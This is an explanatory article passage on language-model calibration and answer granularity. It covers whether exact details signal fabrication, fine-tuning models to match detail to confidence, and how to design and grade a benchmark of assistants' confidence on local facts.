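Wu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in larger models. The table shows the signed gap on events after each model's cutoff, without search and with unrestricted search. The paper labels only two of its three search settings for these results, so the figures are matched to the right settings only if their order is the same as in the accuracy results.

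| Question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | +7.1 → −2.9 | +44.8 → +7.6 | +4.5 → 0.0 |
| Altered claims | +21.1 → +51.1 | −11.9 → +11.5 | +14.1 → +29.2 |
| Four options | −0.5 → +0.7 | −0.8 → −0.3 | +33.2 → +16.9 |

Search brought confidence closer to accuracy on true claims, because the models could find the paper that confirmed them. On altered claims, finding the paper often led the models to the wrong answer. One question was whether a study would show that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of an oxide support "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the paper, which reported the general result, and answered yes. Its answer did not account for the particle size, which the paper's summary does not mention.

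With true and altered claims weighted equally, search raised GPT-5.4's average stated confidence by about 12 points but its accuracy by only 2. It raised DeepSeek's confidence by 15 points and its accuracy by 10. Claude's confidence rose by only 3 points while its accuracy rose by 10, so search improved its calibration overall.

The results for altered claims are less certain than the others. A claim that one paper doesn't support may still be true, so some of the official answers could be wrong. The models' confidence scores may also measure different things. In one published example, DeepSeek answered "no" with a confidence of 35%, which could have been its estimate of the probability of "yes". The comparison included only 123 events after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

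Training can make a searching model's confidence more informative. Xuan and colleagues rewarded small models for right answers and for suitable confidence. A right answer with stated confidence *q* earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂*q*², where β₁ and β₂ set the weight given to confidence. Since a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, the model can't score as well by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Training with calibration rewards reduced ECE by up to 68% compared with the other methods they tested, and the best version also improved AUROC by up to 17%.

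## Whether an exact detail is a sign of fabrication

Some people distrust exact details in an assistant's answers. They assume that a full date, a figure with a decimal point or a journal reference is more likely to be made up than a general statement. This belief combines three claims:

- An exact answer is less likely to be true than a vaguer answer that follows from it. This is a matter of logic.
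- In some fields, most of the exact details that assistants give are wrong. This depends on how accurate they are in that field.
- Wrong answers contain more exact detail than right ones. This is an empirical claim, and exactness is a warning sign in itself only if it is true.

### Exact answers and the vaguer ones they imply

If Joan Petrie became clerk of Harlow County on January 4, 2010, she also became clerk in January 2010, in 2010 and in the 2010s. The full date can't be right unless all the vaguer answers are right too, so it can't be more probable than any of them. Researchers use the word "granularity" for how specific an answer is.

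A model can be much less accurate about exact dates than about years. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four open-weight models when prominent people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, got 38% of the dates right, but 75% were right when the researchers cut its answers down to the year. More than a third of its answers therefore had the right year but a day or month that was wrong or that the reference data could not confirm.

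The wrong answers about Adam Kalai's dissertation were also partly right. Kalai and colleagues report that ChatGPT placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007. Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so all three models would have been right if they had answered only "at an American university in the 2000s".

Adding details to an answer has a similar effect, because each one is another chance to be wrong. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, a collection of statistics, cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking without web access: 3.1% of the model's claims contained a factual error, but 10.9% of its responses contained at least one major error.

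The logic applies only when the vaguer answer follows from the exact one, so it does not show that exact statements are generally less reliable than vague ones. "Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in February 1980" is true, though it is more exact than the false statement "Joan Petrie became clerk in the 2000s."

### Fields where most exact details are wrong

American county statistics are one such field. GPT-4.1 gave a figure for every numerical question in *LocalBench*, and about 94% of its figures were outside the test's 2% margin. A reader would have been right to distrust nearly all of them, although some may have been near misses rather than fabrications.

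In other settings, most exact answers are right. Each SimpleQA question calls for one short, exact answer. According to EliteContentMarketer, GPT-4o got 38.2% of them right, while a version with web search got 90%. Search made the answers much more reliable, though the questions required the same precision in both cases. Even without search, Claude Fable 5.2 was right in about 87% of its attempts on AA-Omniscience, which also requires exact answers.

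The chance that an answer is wrong also depends on how readily the model guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models that got about the same share of SimpleQA questions right. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. So 76% of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with 54% of GPT-5-thinking-mini's.

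### What exactness adds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader can learn from the fact that an answer is exact. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an exact answer is wrong = (wrong answers / right answers) × (*w* / *r*)

Here *w* is the share of wrong answers that are exact, and *r* is the share of right answers that are exact. The first fraction gives the odds that the answer is wrong before the reader considers how exact it is. Exactness raises those odds only if *w* is larger than *r*.

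GPT-4.1 gave exact figures whether it was right or wrong, so *w* and *r* were both 100% and their ratio was 1. Noticing that a figure was exact therefore did not change the odds that it was wrong, which were about 15 to 1. The table compares this with GPT-4o with search, assuming that all its SimpleQA answers were exact and that those not marked right were wrong. The last two rows show invented models with the same accuracy as GPT-4o with search.

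| Model | Wrong to right, all answers | *w* | *r* | Ratio | Chance that an exact answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, county figures | 15 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 94% |
| GPT-4o with search, SimpleQA | 1 to 9 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| More exact when wrong | 1 to 9 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| More exact when right | 1 to 9 | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 4% |

Distrusting every exact figure would be correct 94% of the time for GPT-4.1's county statistics and wrong 90% of the time for GPT-4o's SimpleQA answers. The results differ because the models' accuracy on the questions differs, and a reader can't judge that accuracy from how exact the answers are. If a model always gives exact answers, their exactness can't help separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

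An exact detail is a strong sign of fabrication when it is more precise than anyone could know. For many people in the ancient world, historians know only the year or century of birth. No source could support an exact birthday for such a person, so *r* is zero, and an assistant that gives one has almost certainly invented it or copied someone else's invention. An exact date for a county clerk's first day in office is less suspicious, because the county probably recorded it.

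### Are wrong answers more exact than right ones?

Few studies have directly compared how exact right and wrong answers are, but Ellinger and Groh's results let us put an upper limit on the difference. They also asked the models where people were born and died. Their scoring gives a right answer 1 point if it names a city or something more specific, and 0.8 points or less if it names only a region, country or continent.

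Based on the published totals, each model's right answers about places averaged at least 0.99 points before any further training. At least 95% of those answers must therefore have named a city or something more specific. Even if every wrong answer did too, exactness would have been at most 1.05 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, which is far too small a difference to help a reader tell them apart.

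The same calculation for dates gives upper limits of about 1.1 for Ministral and Qwen3.5-9B, 1.5 for Gemma 4 31B and 2 for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model. The true ratios could be well below these limits. The scoring also raises the limits slightly, because it counts a full date as wrong if the reference data gives only a year. All four models are much smaller than the leading assistants, and the people in the test are well known, so the results may not apply to a question about a county clerk.

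### Invented references

References to research papers are a good test case because a false one can look exactly like a real one, with authors, a title, a journal and a year.

Jake Linardon and colleagues studied fabricated citations in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (JMIR Mental Health, 2025). They had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three disorders and checked all 176 references. The model had fabricated 35 of them, or about 20%. The rate was 6% for major depression, which researchers have studied extensively, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures.

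A reference on body dysmorphic disorder was almost five times as likely to be fabricated as one on depression, although both had the same format. Limited research on the topic was a much better warning sign than the exactness of the reference.

The study also shows that fine details can be wrong when the rest of an answer is right. Of the 141 references to real papers, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, the string of characters that identifies a paper online. Someone who rejected every reference with a faulty DOI would have discarded many real papers.

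Earlier models invented references more often. Lenz, a claim-checking site, cites a 2024 paper on medical literature reviews in which 28.6% of GPT-4's references were hallucinated, compared with 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. The paper counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so some may have been garbled versions of real references.

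### Long answers and short ones

People may also take a long answer as a sign that the assistant is covering for a lack of knowledge. There is some support for this in "verbosity compensation", which nss magazine describes as a tendency of chatbots to use more words when they are unsure. But *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, the 2024 paper that introduced the term, counts ambiguous wording, repetition of the question and long lists of possible answers as verbosity. Ambiguous wording is close to the opposite of exact detail, so the finding does not show that wrong answers are more exact.

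The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate* reports that in tests by Giskard, a company that evaluates AI models, many models gave more false information when users asked them to be concise. A short answer may leave no room to qualify a claim or correct a false assumption in the question.

### The 34% figure

According to a popular statistic, AI models are 34% more likely to use confident language when they are wrong than when they are right. Writers often credit it to MIT. Yaseen's blog post *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong* applies it to words such as "definitely" and "certainly" but gives no source, and mentions MIT only in connection with Thermometer, a method for correcting models' confidence. Four Dots, a marketing company, attributes the general finding to MIT researchers in January 2025. EliteContentMarketer's collection, which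 links each statistic to the organization that published it, does not include the figure.

There is no identifiable study behind the 34% figure. MIT researchers have worked on overconfidence, but they did not measure it by counting confident words. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a method that compares a model's answers with those of similar models, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

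The figure may seem plausible because it resembles better-supported findings. Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer of Carnegie Mellon University found that models including ChatGPT and Gemini regularly overestimated their accuracy, according to Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025). But a model can be overconfident in all its answers and still be more confident in the right ones. A later Axios article, *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, describes wrong answers given in "hyper-confident language" but doesn't compare that language with the language of right answers.

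Even if the statistic were true, confident language would be a weak warning, only 1.34 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, confident wording would raise the chance of an error only to 13%. Yaseen's post also contradicts the statistic by saying that true and fabricated claims sound identical, which would make the ratio 1.

The limited evidence suggests that confident wording is slightly less common in wrong answers than in right ones. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, wrong answers lacked a clear hedge about 0.85 times as often as right answers did. Lacking a hedge is not the same as using a word like "definitely", but both convey confidence.

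### Why people read precision as confidence

Among people, precision often indicates knowledge. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Morris Goldsmith, Asher Koriat and Amit Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002), participants answered questions about quantities and dates both precisely and roughly, then chose which answer to give. They tended to give the precise answer if they were confident enough in it and the rough one otherwise. A listener who knows that speakers do this can reasonably take a precise answer as a sign of confidence.

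Speakers also have a reason to be precise, because listeners value precision. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Most preferred the first, even though the correct number was 159 and only the second range included it. They accepted a small error in exchange for a more informative answer.

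In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people judged those who gave precise estimates to be more confident than those who gave round ones. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), by Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz, reports that people treated "365 days" as a more exact estimate than "one year", unless they had reason to doubt that the speaker was knowledgeable and trying to be helpful.

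Exact detail suggests confidence only if the speaker gives less detail when less sure. The four models that Ellinger and Groh tested rarely did so by default. They usually named a city or gave a full date, and they almost never declined to answer. A reader who expects such a model to adjust its detail as people ordinarily do in conversation will infer confidence from detail that the model would have given anyway.

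These psychological studies tested how people judge other people, so they do not show how much a precise figure from an AI assistant affects trust. The closest evidence comes from the UC Irvine experiments, where participants trusted longer explanations more, but the researchers did not vary how exact the answers were.

### Matching detail to what the model knows

Exactness would become useful evidence of accuracy if assistants, like people, made their answers only as precise as their information allowed. An assistant that has information on the year of an event but not the day could give only the year.

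*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva, 2024) introduced a way to test this, called GRANOLA QA. Each question has several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. When the question is who wrote the novel *The Golden Gate*, the answers are Alistair MacLean, "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them, and a separate informativeness score gives more credit for a more specific match.

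The paper also introduced Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). With DRAG, the model answers a question several times and produces the most specific answer consistent with those responses. If the responses give different days in 1879, it answers "1879". DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average compared with ordinary answers, and by more on questions about rare subjects.

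Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a version that lets the user choose an acceptable error rate:

1. Sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and start with the largest group.
2. Add the groups closest in meaning one after another, to form larger and larger sets. For the date of Brexit, "2020" would come first, then "2019", then "2016".
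3. Have a language model write a statement that covers each set but excludes the remaining answers.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be for the error rate to stay below the chosen limit.

The method gives a statistical guarantee, but only on average over questions like those in the last step. If few of them are local, the error rate on local questions could be far above the limit. Jiang and colleagues also report that their method made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. Their scoring did not penalize vague answers, so the smaller model's answers were not necessarily more useful.

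### Training a model to be less exact

Both methods need many samples for each question. Ellinger and Groh instead fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples) to give the right amount of detail in their first answer. They used birth and death dates and places for 1,640 people whose biographies Wikipedia's editors consider especially important.

For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared, which could be a day, a year or only a century. They rewrote the model's own answers to give that value and nothing more precise. If the model gave enough usable answers but no value reached 16, the training answer was "I don't know". They also added 69 to 85 examples per model from the GRANOLA QA data to help the model do the same on other subjects.

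To measure the result, they scored each right answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities:

score = log(*P* / *R*) / log(*P* / *F*)

*P* is the range of possibilities before the answer, *R* is the range left after it, and *F* is the range the most precise possible answer would leave. For dates, *P* is 1,000 years and *F* is one day. For places, *P* is the 1,092 cities in the data and *F* is a single city. An answer that names only a country leaves 32 cities on average.

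| Date | Score | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.51 |
| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Month | 0.73 | | |
| Day | 1.00 | City | 1.00 |

A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and declining scores 0. The average over all questions is the model's utility. Under this rule, the best level of detail depends on how sure the model is at each level. Suppose a model has these chances of being right about when Joan Petrie took office:

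| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2010 | 40% | −0.20 |
| January 2010 | 60% | +0.04 |
| 2010 | 95% | +0.46 |
| The 2010s | 98% | +0.33 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 |

The year is the best answer. Even with complete confidence in the year, the model would need at least 77% confidence in the day for the full date to be worth giving.

Fine-tuning made all four models more accurate on dates, mostly by making their answers less exact. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning, with error rates and average scores of right answers calculated from the published figures.

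| Model | Right | Wrong | Average score of right answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 0.87 → 0.32 | −0.74 → 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 0.98 → 0.57 | −0.24 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.20 → 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 0.92 → 0.82 | −0.03 → 0.16 |

The results for places were less consistent. Utility rose for the three smaller models but fell slightly for Gemma, from 0.19 to 0.17. Ministral's correct answers fell from 44% to 32%, but its wrong answers fell from 56% to 6% because it declined most of the questions.

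Gemma did better with a much simpler method. Cutting every date to the year gave it a utility of 0.30, about twice the 0.16 it reached with fine-tuning. For Ministral and Qwen, fine-tuning beat this method on dates, even though the researchers chose the best cutoff after seeing the test results. Telling Gemma to give only as much detail as it was confident in raised its utility on places to 0.33, the best result of any method for that model. The same instruction made Ministral worse, so users can't rely on it.

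Fine-tuning made exactness more informative. Using three sets of questions on other subjects, the researchers compared the questions on which the original model had the lowest and highest token probabilities. All four models' answers became less exact more often on the low-confidence questions. The odds of a less exact answer were 11 times as high on low-confidence questions as on high-confidence ones for Qwen on GRANOLA QA, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA.

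The 16-of-20 rule, however, measures how consistent a model's answers are, and consistent answers can be wrong. Gemma gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 samples. He was born in 1893, but the fine-tuned model still gave 1898. If a model names Joan Petrie 20 times out of 20, the rule would likewise make her name the training answer even after Carl Dunning has taken over.

### Answers that are correct but useless

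If tests reward accuracy alone, a model can do well with very vague answers. LFM's accuracy on dates rises to 87% when the researchers reduce its answers to the century, but few people who ask for a birth date want only the century. Fine-tuning also causes some of this vagueness. After training, LFM's correct answers had an average score of 0.32, lower than the score for naming the right decade.

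The utility formula reduces this problem by giving only 0.18 points for naming a century, but its results depend on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored wrong answers as 0 instead of −1, all four models did worse on places after fine-tuning than before. The training is therefore worthwhile for places only if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, which is probably true for someone who needs to know where to file a document but isn't true for a player guessing in a pub quiz.

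The researchers also compared answers on types of question that they had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They ranked right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and if both answers were right, they preferred the more specific one. The fine-tuned LFM won 46% of comparisons with the original and lost 4%. The fine-tuned Gemma won 14% and lost 47%, mostly because it gave wrong answers to questions that the original had declined.

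Generic answers such as "an author" exposed a weakness in this rule. They won more often than they lost against every model, before and after fine-tuning, because they were nearly always correct. Fine-tuning still added some information, raising the share of Gemma's answers that were both right and more specific than the generic answer from 25% to 32%.

A correct answer can give little information. When asked who wrote the poem *Henriade*, the original LFM named Jean Racine. The fine-tuned model said that a French author wrote it, which is true because Voltaire was French. When asked whom the actor Paul Gross married, the fine-tuned Qwen replaced a wrong name with "a Canadian actress and producer".

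Coarser answers work better for dates and places than for names. A user who wants to know how long Joan Petrie served may be satisfied with the year she started. But a coarser answer to "Who is the clerk of Harlow County?" would be something like "an elected official", which the user already knows. An assistant that is unsure of the name would do better to say so and give the courthouse's telephone number, if it knows it.

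## Designing a test that shows where confidence and accuracy differ

Neither *LocalBench* nor AA-Omniscience shows how well calibrated assistants are on local facts. A researcher could test this through a developer interface, where they can switch web search on and off.

1. Divide the questions into 12 strata by number of sources, place and date.
2. Draw questions at random within each stratum, and have two people find each answer independently in original records.
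3. Add control questions about things that do not exist and about facts that changed recently.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, at two or three levels of granularity, with search off and then on.
5. After each answer, ask for the probability that it is correct. Repeat the most exact version of the question four more times to measure sampling agreement.
6. Mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and record any hedge.
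7. For each stratum, calculate the signed gap (average stated confidence minus accuracy) and its uncertainty.

### Choosing the questions

Two levels of rarity, three kinds of place and two periods give 12 strata:

| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sources that record the answer | Many (more than 50); few (one to five) |
| Place | The whole country; a large city; a county of under 20,000 people |
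| Date | Settled (two years or more before the earliest cutoff of the models tested); recent (after the latest cutoff) |

Each question needs one checkable answer and a stated date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses facts that never change or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, which would exclude most facts about a small county. Dates, places and figures suit the main strata best because less precise versions of them are still useful. For example, the tester can ask for the day, month or year Joan Petrie became clerk of Harlow County.

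The tester should not favor questions that models get wrong, which is a common way to keep benchmarks difficult. For *SimpleQA Verified*, when several questions shared a source, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) preferred one that three leading models had all missed. This is reasonable for ranking models but distorts measured calibration. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on 100 questions and gets 60 right. If the tester discards half of the correctly answered questions, the model's measured accuracy falls to 43%, and it appears overconfident by 17 points despite being perfectly calibrated on the full set.

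Two control sets separate causes of error that the main strata mix together. One has 100 questions about invented places and events, with names built like those in PhantomBench. The best response to these is to abstain or point out the problem. The other has 100 questions about well-documented posts whose holder changed after the cutoff. The tester records both the former and current holders to identify stale answers, and asks each question once with a date and once in the ordinary form, "Who is the…?"

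### Asking for an answer and a confidence

Stated confidence depends on the format of the confidence question as well as its wording. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a percentage, a choice of five labels such as "fairly confident", and a decision to answer or pass. The correlations between the three ranged from only −0.07 to 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so passing made sense only below 67% confidence. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

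Small changes in wording matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated 100 answers from 0 to 1 under two similar instructions, and the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* also reports that stated confidence was fairly stable when the scale or a few words changed, but less stable with verbal labels and in smaller models. The tester should therefore use one numerical question throughout and try a second format on a sample. Asking for the percentage after the answer keeps the request from changing the answer.

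Instructions about length can also affect performance. Giskard's finding about concise answers, mentioned earlier, comes from its Phare benchmark and covers only questions based on satirical articles and other misleading sources. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models these questions with either neutral instructions or instructions to be brief. Eleven models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with performance falling by up to 20%.

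A response passed if it did not present the satirical claim as fact. For some questions, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. The results therefore show that answering briefly makes models less able to resist a false premise, but not how brevity affects accuracy on ordinary questions about a county. The researchers checked whether their model graders preferred long answers, and found three errors among 50 short responses and three among 50 others.

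The models in that study are now old. Giskard's update, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), reports little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but gives no separate results for concise answers. The main test should set no answer length and repeat a random sample of questions with an instruction to be brief.

### How many questions

The number of answers needed depends on the expected accuracy, *a*, and the acceptable margin of error, *m*:

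*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*²

The 1.96 gives a 95% interval. At 30% accuracy and a margin of 5 points either way, *n* = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 after rounding up.

| Expected accuracy | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 35 |
| 30% | 323 | 81 |
| 50% | 385 | 97 |

These figures assume that confidence varies little within a stratum. If it varies more, the tester should subtract correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from confidence for each answer and use the spread of those differences.

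Twelve strata of 323 questions make 3,876 questions. Asking each one at three levels of granularity, with search off and on, plus the repeats, produces 54,264 answers per model. At an assumed 3 cents an answer, that costs about $1,600. Grading may cost more, since Le Jeune and colleagues spent $1.89 generating answers to their ordinary factual questions and $21.97 having three models grade them. The largest expense is finding the right answers. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every question, that takes 1,938 hours, nearly a year for one full-time employee.

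A smaller version uses 81 questions per stratum, 972 in all, and cuts the checking to 486 hours. The margin of error for each stratum widens to 10 points. But each kind of place appears in four strata, so the tester has 324 questions about small counties and can estimate the assistant's overall accuracy on them to within 5 points. The tester can then add questions only to the strata where the result is unclear. Repeating only a random third of the questions would also save money.

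Comparing search on with search off takes fewer questions because both settings use the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference question by question. If the two sets of scores have similar spreads and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with using two separate sets of questions.

### Questions and answers that are not independent

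Five questions about one county provide less information than five about different counties, because a model that knows little about the county may miss them all. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With five questions per county and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 323 questions then give the same precision as 179 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 to 6.7 points. Asking one question per county avoids the problem. If that is impossible, the sample should include at least about 50 counties.

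Similar questions can also make a sample narrower than it looks. Haas and colleagues found that the original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

Asking the same question repeatedly reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the repeats for each question, because counting five answers as five questions would make the result look more certain than it is. Miller also advises against lowering the model's "temperature" setting to reduce randomness, which can change the model's accuracy and would distort sampling agreement.

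### Finding the right answer when few records exist

The tester has to check most local facts with the body that keeps the record. In Harlow County, the tester would read the minutes of the meeting at which Petrie took office or call the courthouse, and save a dated copy of the evidence. If two sources disagree and neither is clearly better, the tester should drop the question.

Another approach is to ask models about a person who can check the answers. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the results against his own knowledge. He could identify false details that no public source would settle, such as an invented interest in photography. Of the 33 models in his results, 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine.

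Monperrus's test gives strong evidence about individual claims but weak evidence for ranking models, because it counts errors without dividing by the number of claims. The longest biography, by gpt-oss-20b, had at least ten errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, by GPT-5 nano, which had none. The test also uses only one person and one prompt. A larger version could recruit several hundred little-known people and ask each for one or two questions with short answers. Participants should confirm dates from documents where possible, because people can misremember dates in their own lives.

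Language models cannot replace such records. *HALLMARK* (2026) originally labeled 52 real research papers as fabricated, then corrected the labels using database records. When three models judged these papers, their majority verdict was right for only 33%, compared with 97.5% of 80 references that really were fabricated. A tester who relied on models to establish the truth could therefore mark correct answers about obscure subjects as fabricated and overestimate overconfidence in those strata.

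### Auditing the grader

A grader can misjudge a response even with a reliable reference answer, and exact word matching is especially poor. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. These errors reversed a conclusion about calibration. Adjusted confidence scores had a Brier score 0.239 better than the models' own stated confidence when answers were graded by exact matching, but 0.103 worse when people graded them.

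Model graders do better, but they can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, sometimes because a correct answer was less specific than the reference, and wrongly passed 0.9%. Failing correct answers for being less specific would spoil a test of granularity. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 was more lenient than people, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2 compared with their 1.24. Graders can also miscount abstentions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that one grader accepted invented excuses, such as a claim that no clear records exist, as honest admissions of ignorance.

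The same grader can distort hard and easy strata differently. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A true accuracy of 30% becomes a measured 35.5%, while a true 80% becomes 78%. The model then looks less overconfident on the hard questions and slightly more so on the easy ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

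true accuracy = (measured accuracy + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and *q*₁ is the share of right answers that it marks right. In the example, (0.355 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) recovers the original 30%.

Estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ requires people to mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) describes an audit of 400 answers in which the grader agreed with each of two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that an audit of one model's answers also applies to another's. The audit should also cover rare facts separately, because graders may have as little information about them as the models they grade.

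The correction adds uncertainty. With 323 answers and an audit of 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the margin of error in the example grows from about 5 points to 8. Improving the grader is therefore worthwhile. Feng and colleagues gave their grader facts retrieved using only the question, so the answer could not influence the search. Its average error rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best grader without such facts.

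### Leaked questions and expired answers

Questions published online can end up in the training data of later models. The tester should publish the procedure and a few examples but keep the rest private, and write new questions for each round.

An assistant with search can also find a published test while taking it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested research agents on six sets of medical questions and estimated that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. In one of the older sets, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. The researchers recommend using private or newly written questions and logging every search and page visited.

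They also count it as a leak if an agent finds the article a question came from. That rule is too strict for a test of local facts, because an assistant that searches should find the county's own notice. Only a page that reproduces the test should disqualify an answer.

Official answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests from 2017 to 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to these questions were out of date, though the automated search used to find the current answers was wrong about a tenth of the time. One test still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" lost credit. GPT-4o mini lost credit in this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test. Questions that specify a date mostly avoid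 this problem, but the tester should check the answers to all others on the day of the test.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for one model without search, with 323 questions in each stratum. Accuracy and confidence cover only the questions the model attempted.

| Sources | Place | Date | Attempted | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
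| Many | Country | Settled | 320 | 90% | 96% | −6 | −8 to −3 |
| Many | City | Settled | 310 | 86% | 88% | −2 | −5 to +2 |
| Many | County | Settled | 300 | 84% | 79% | +5 | +1 to +10 |
| Few | Country | Settled | 290 | 80% | 62% | +18 | +13 to +24 |
| Few | City | Settled | 280 | 78% | 48% | +30 | +24 to +36 |
| Few | County | Settled | 265 | 75% | 30% | +45 | +39 to +50 |
| Many | Country | Recent | 120 | 55% | 40% | +15 | +6 to +23 |
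| Many | City | Recent | 80 | 52% | 35% | +17 | +6 to +27 |
| Many | County | Recent | 50 | 50% | 30% | +20 | +6 to +31 |
| Few | Country | Recent | 25 | 46% | 32% | +14 | −6 to +29 |
| Few | City | Recent | 16 | 44% | 31% | +13 | −12 to +30 |
| Few | County | Recent | 11 | 42% | 27% | +15 | −15 to +32 |

The model is underconfident about settled national facts with many sources. It is overconfident about all three kinds of settled fact with few sources, most of all about small counties, where it states 75% confidence but answers 30% of questions correctly. It is also overconfident about recent facts with many sources, though less so, and it declines to answer most of those questions.

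The five-point gap for well-documented county facts is doubtful. Its interval just excludes zero, but a model calibrated in all 12 strata would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one such interval, assuming the strata are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing test results, includes corrections for this. After one of them, Holm's method, the five-point gap is no longer statistically significant, but the seven clearer gaps still are.

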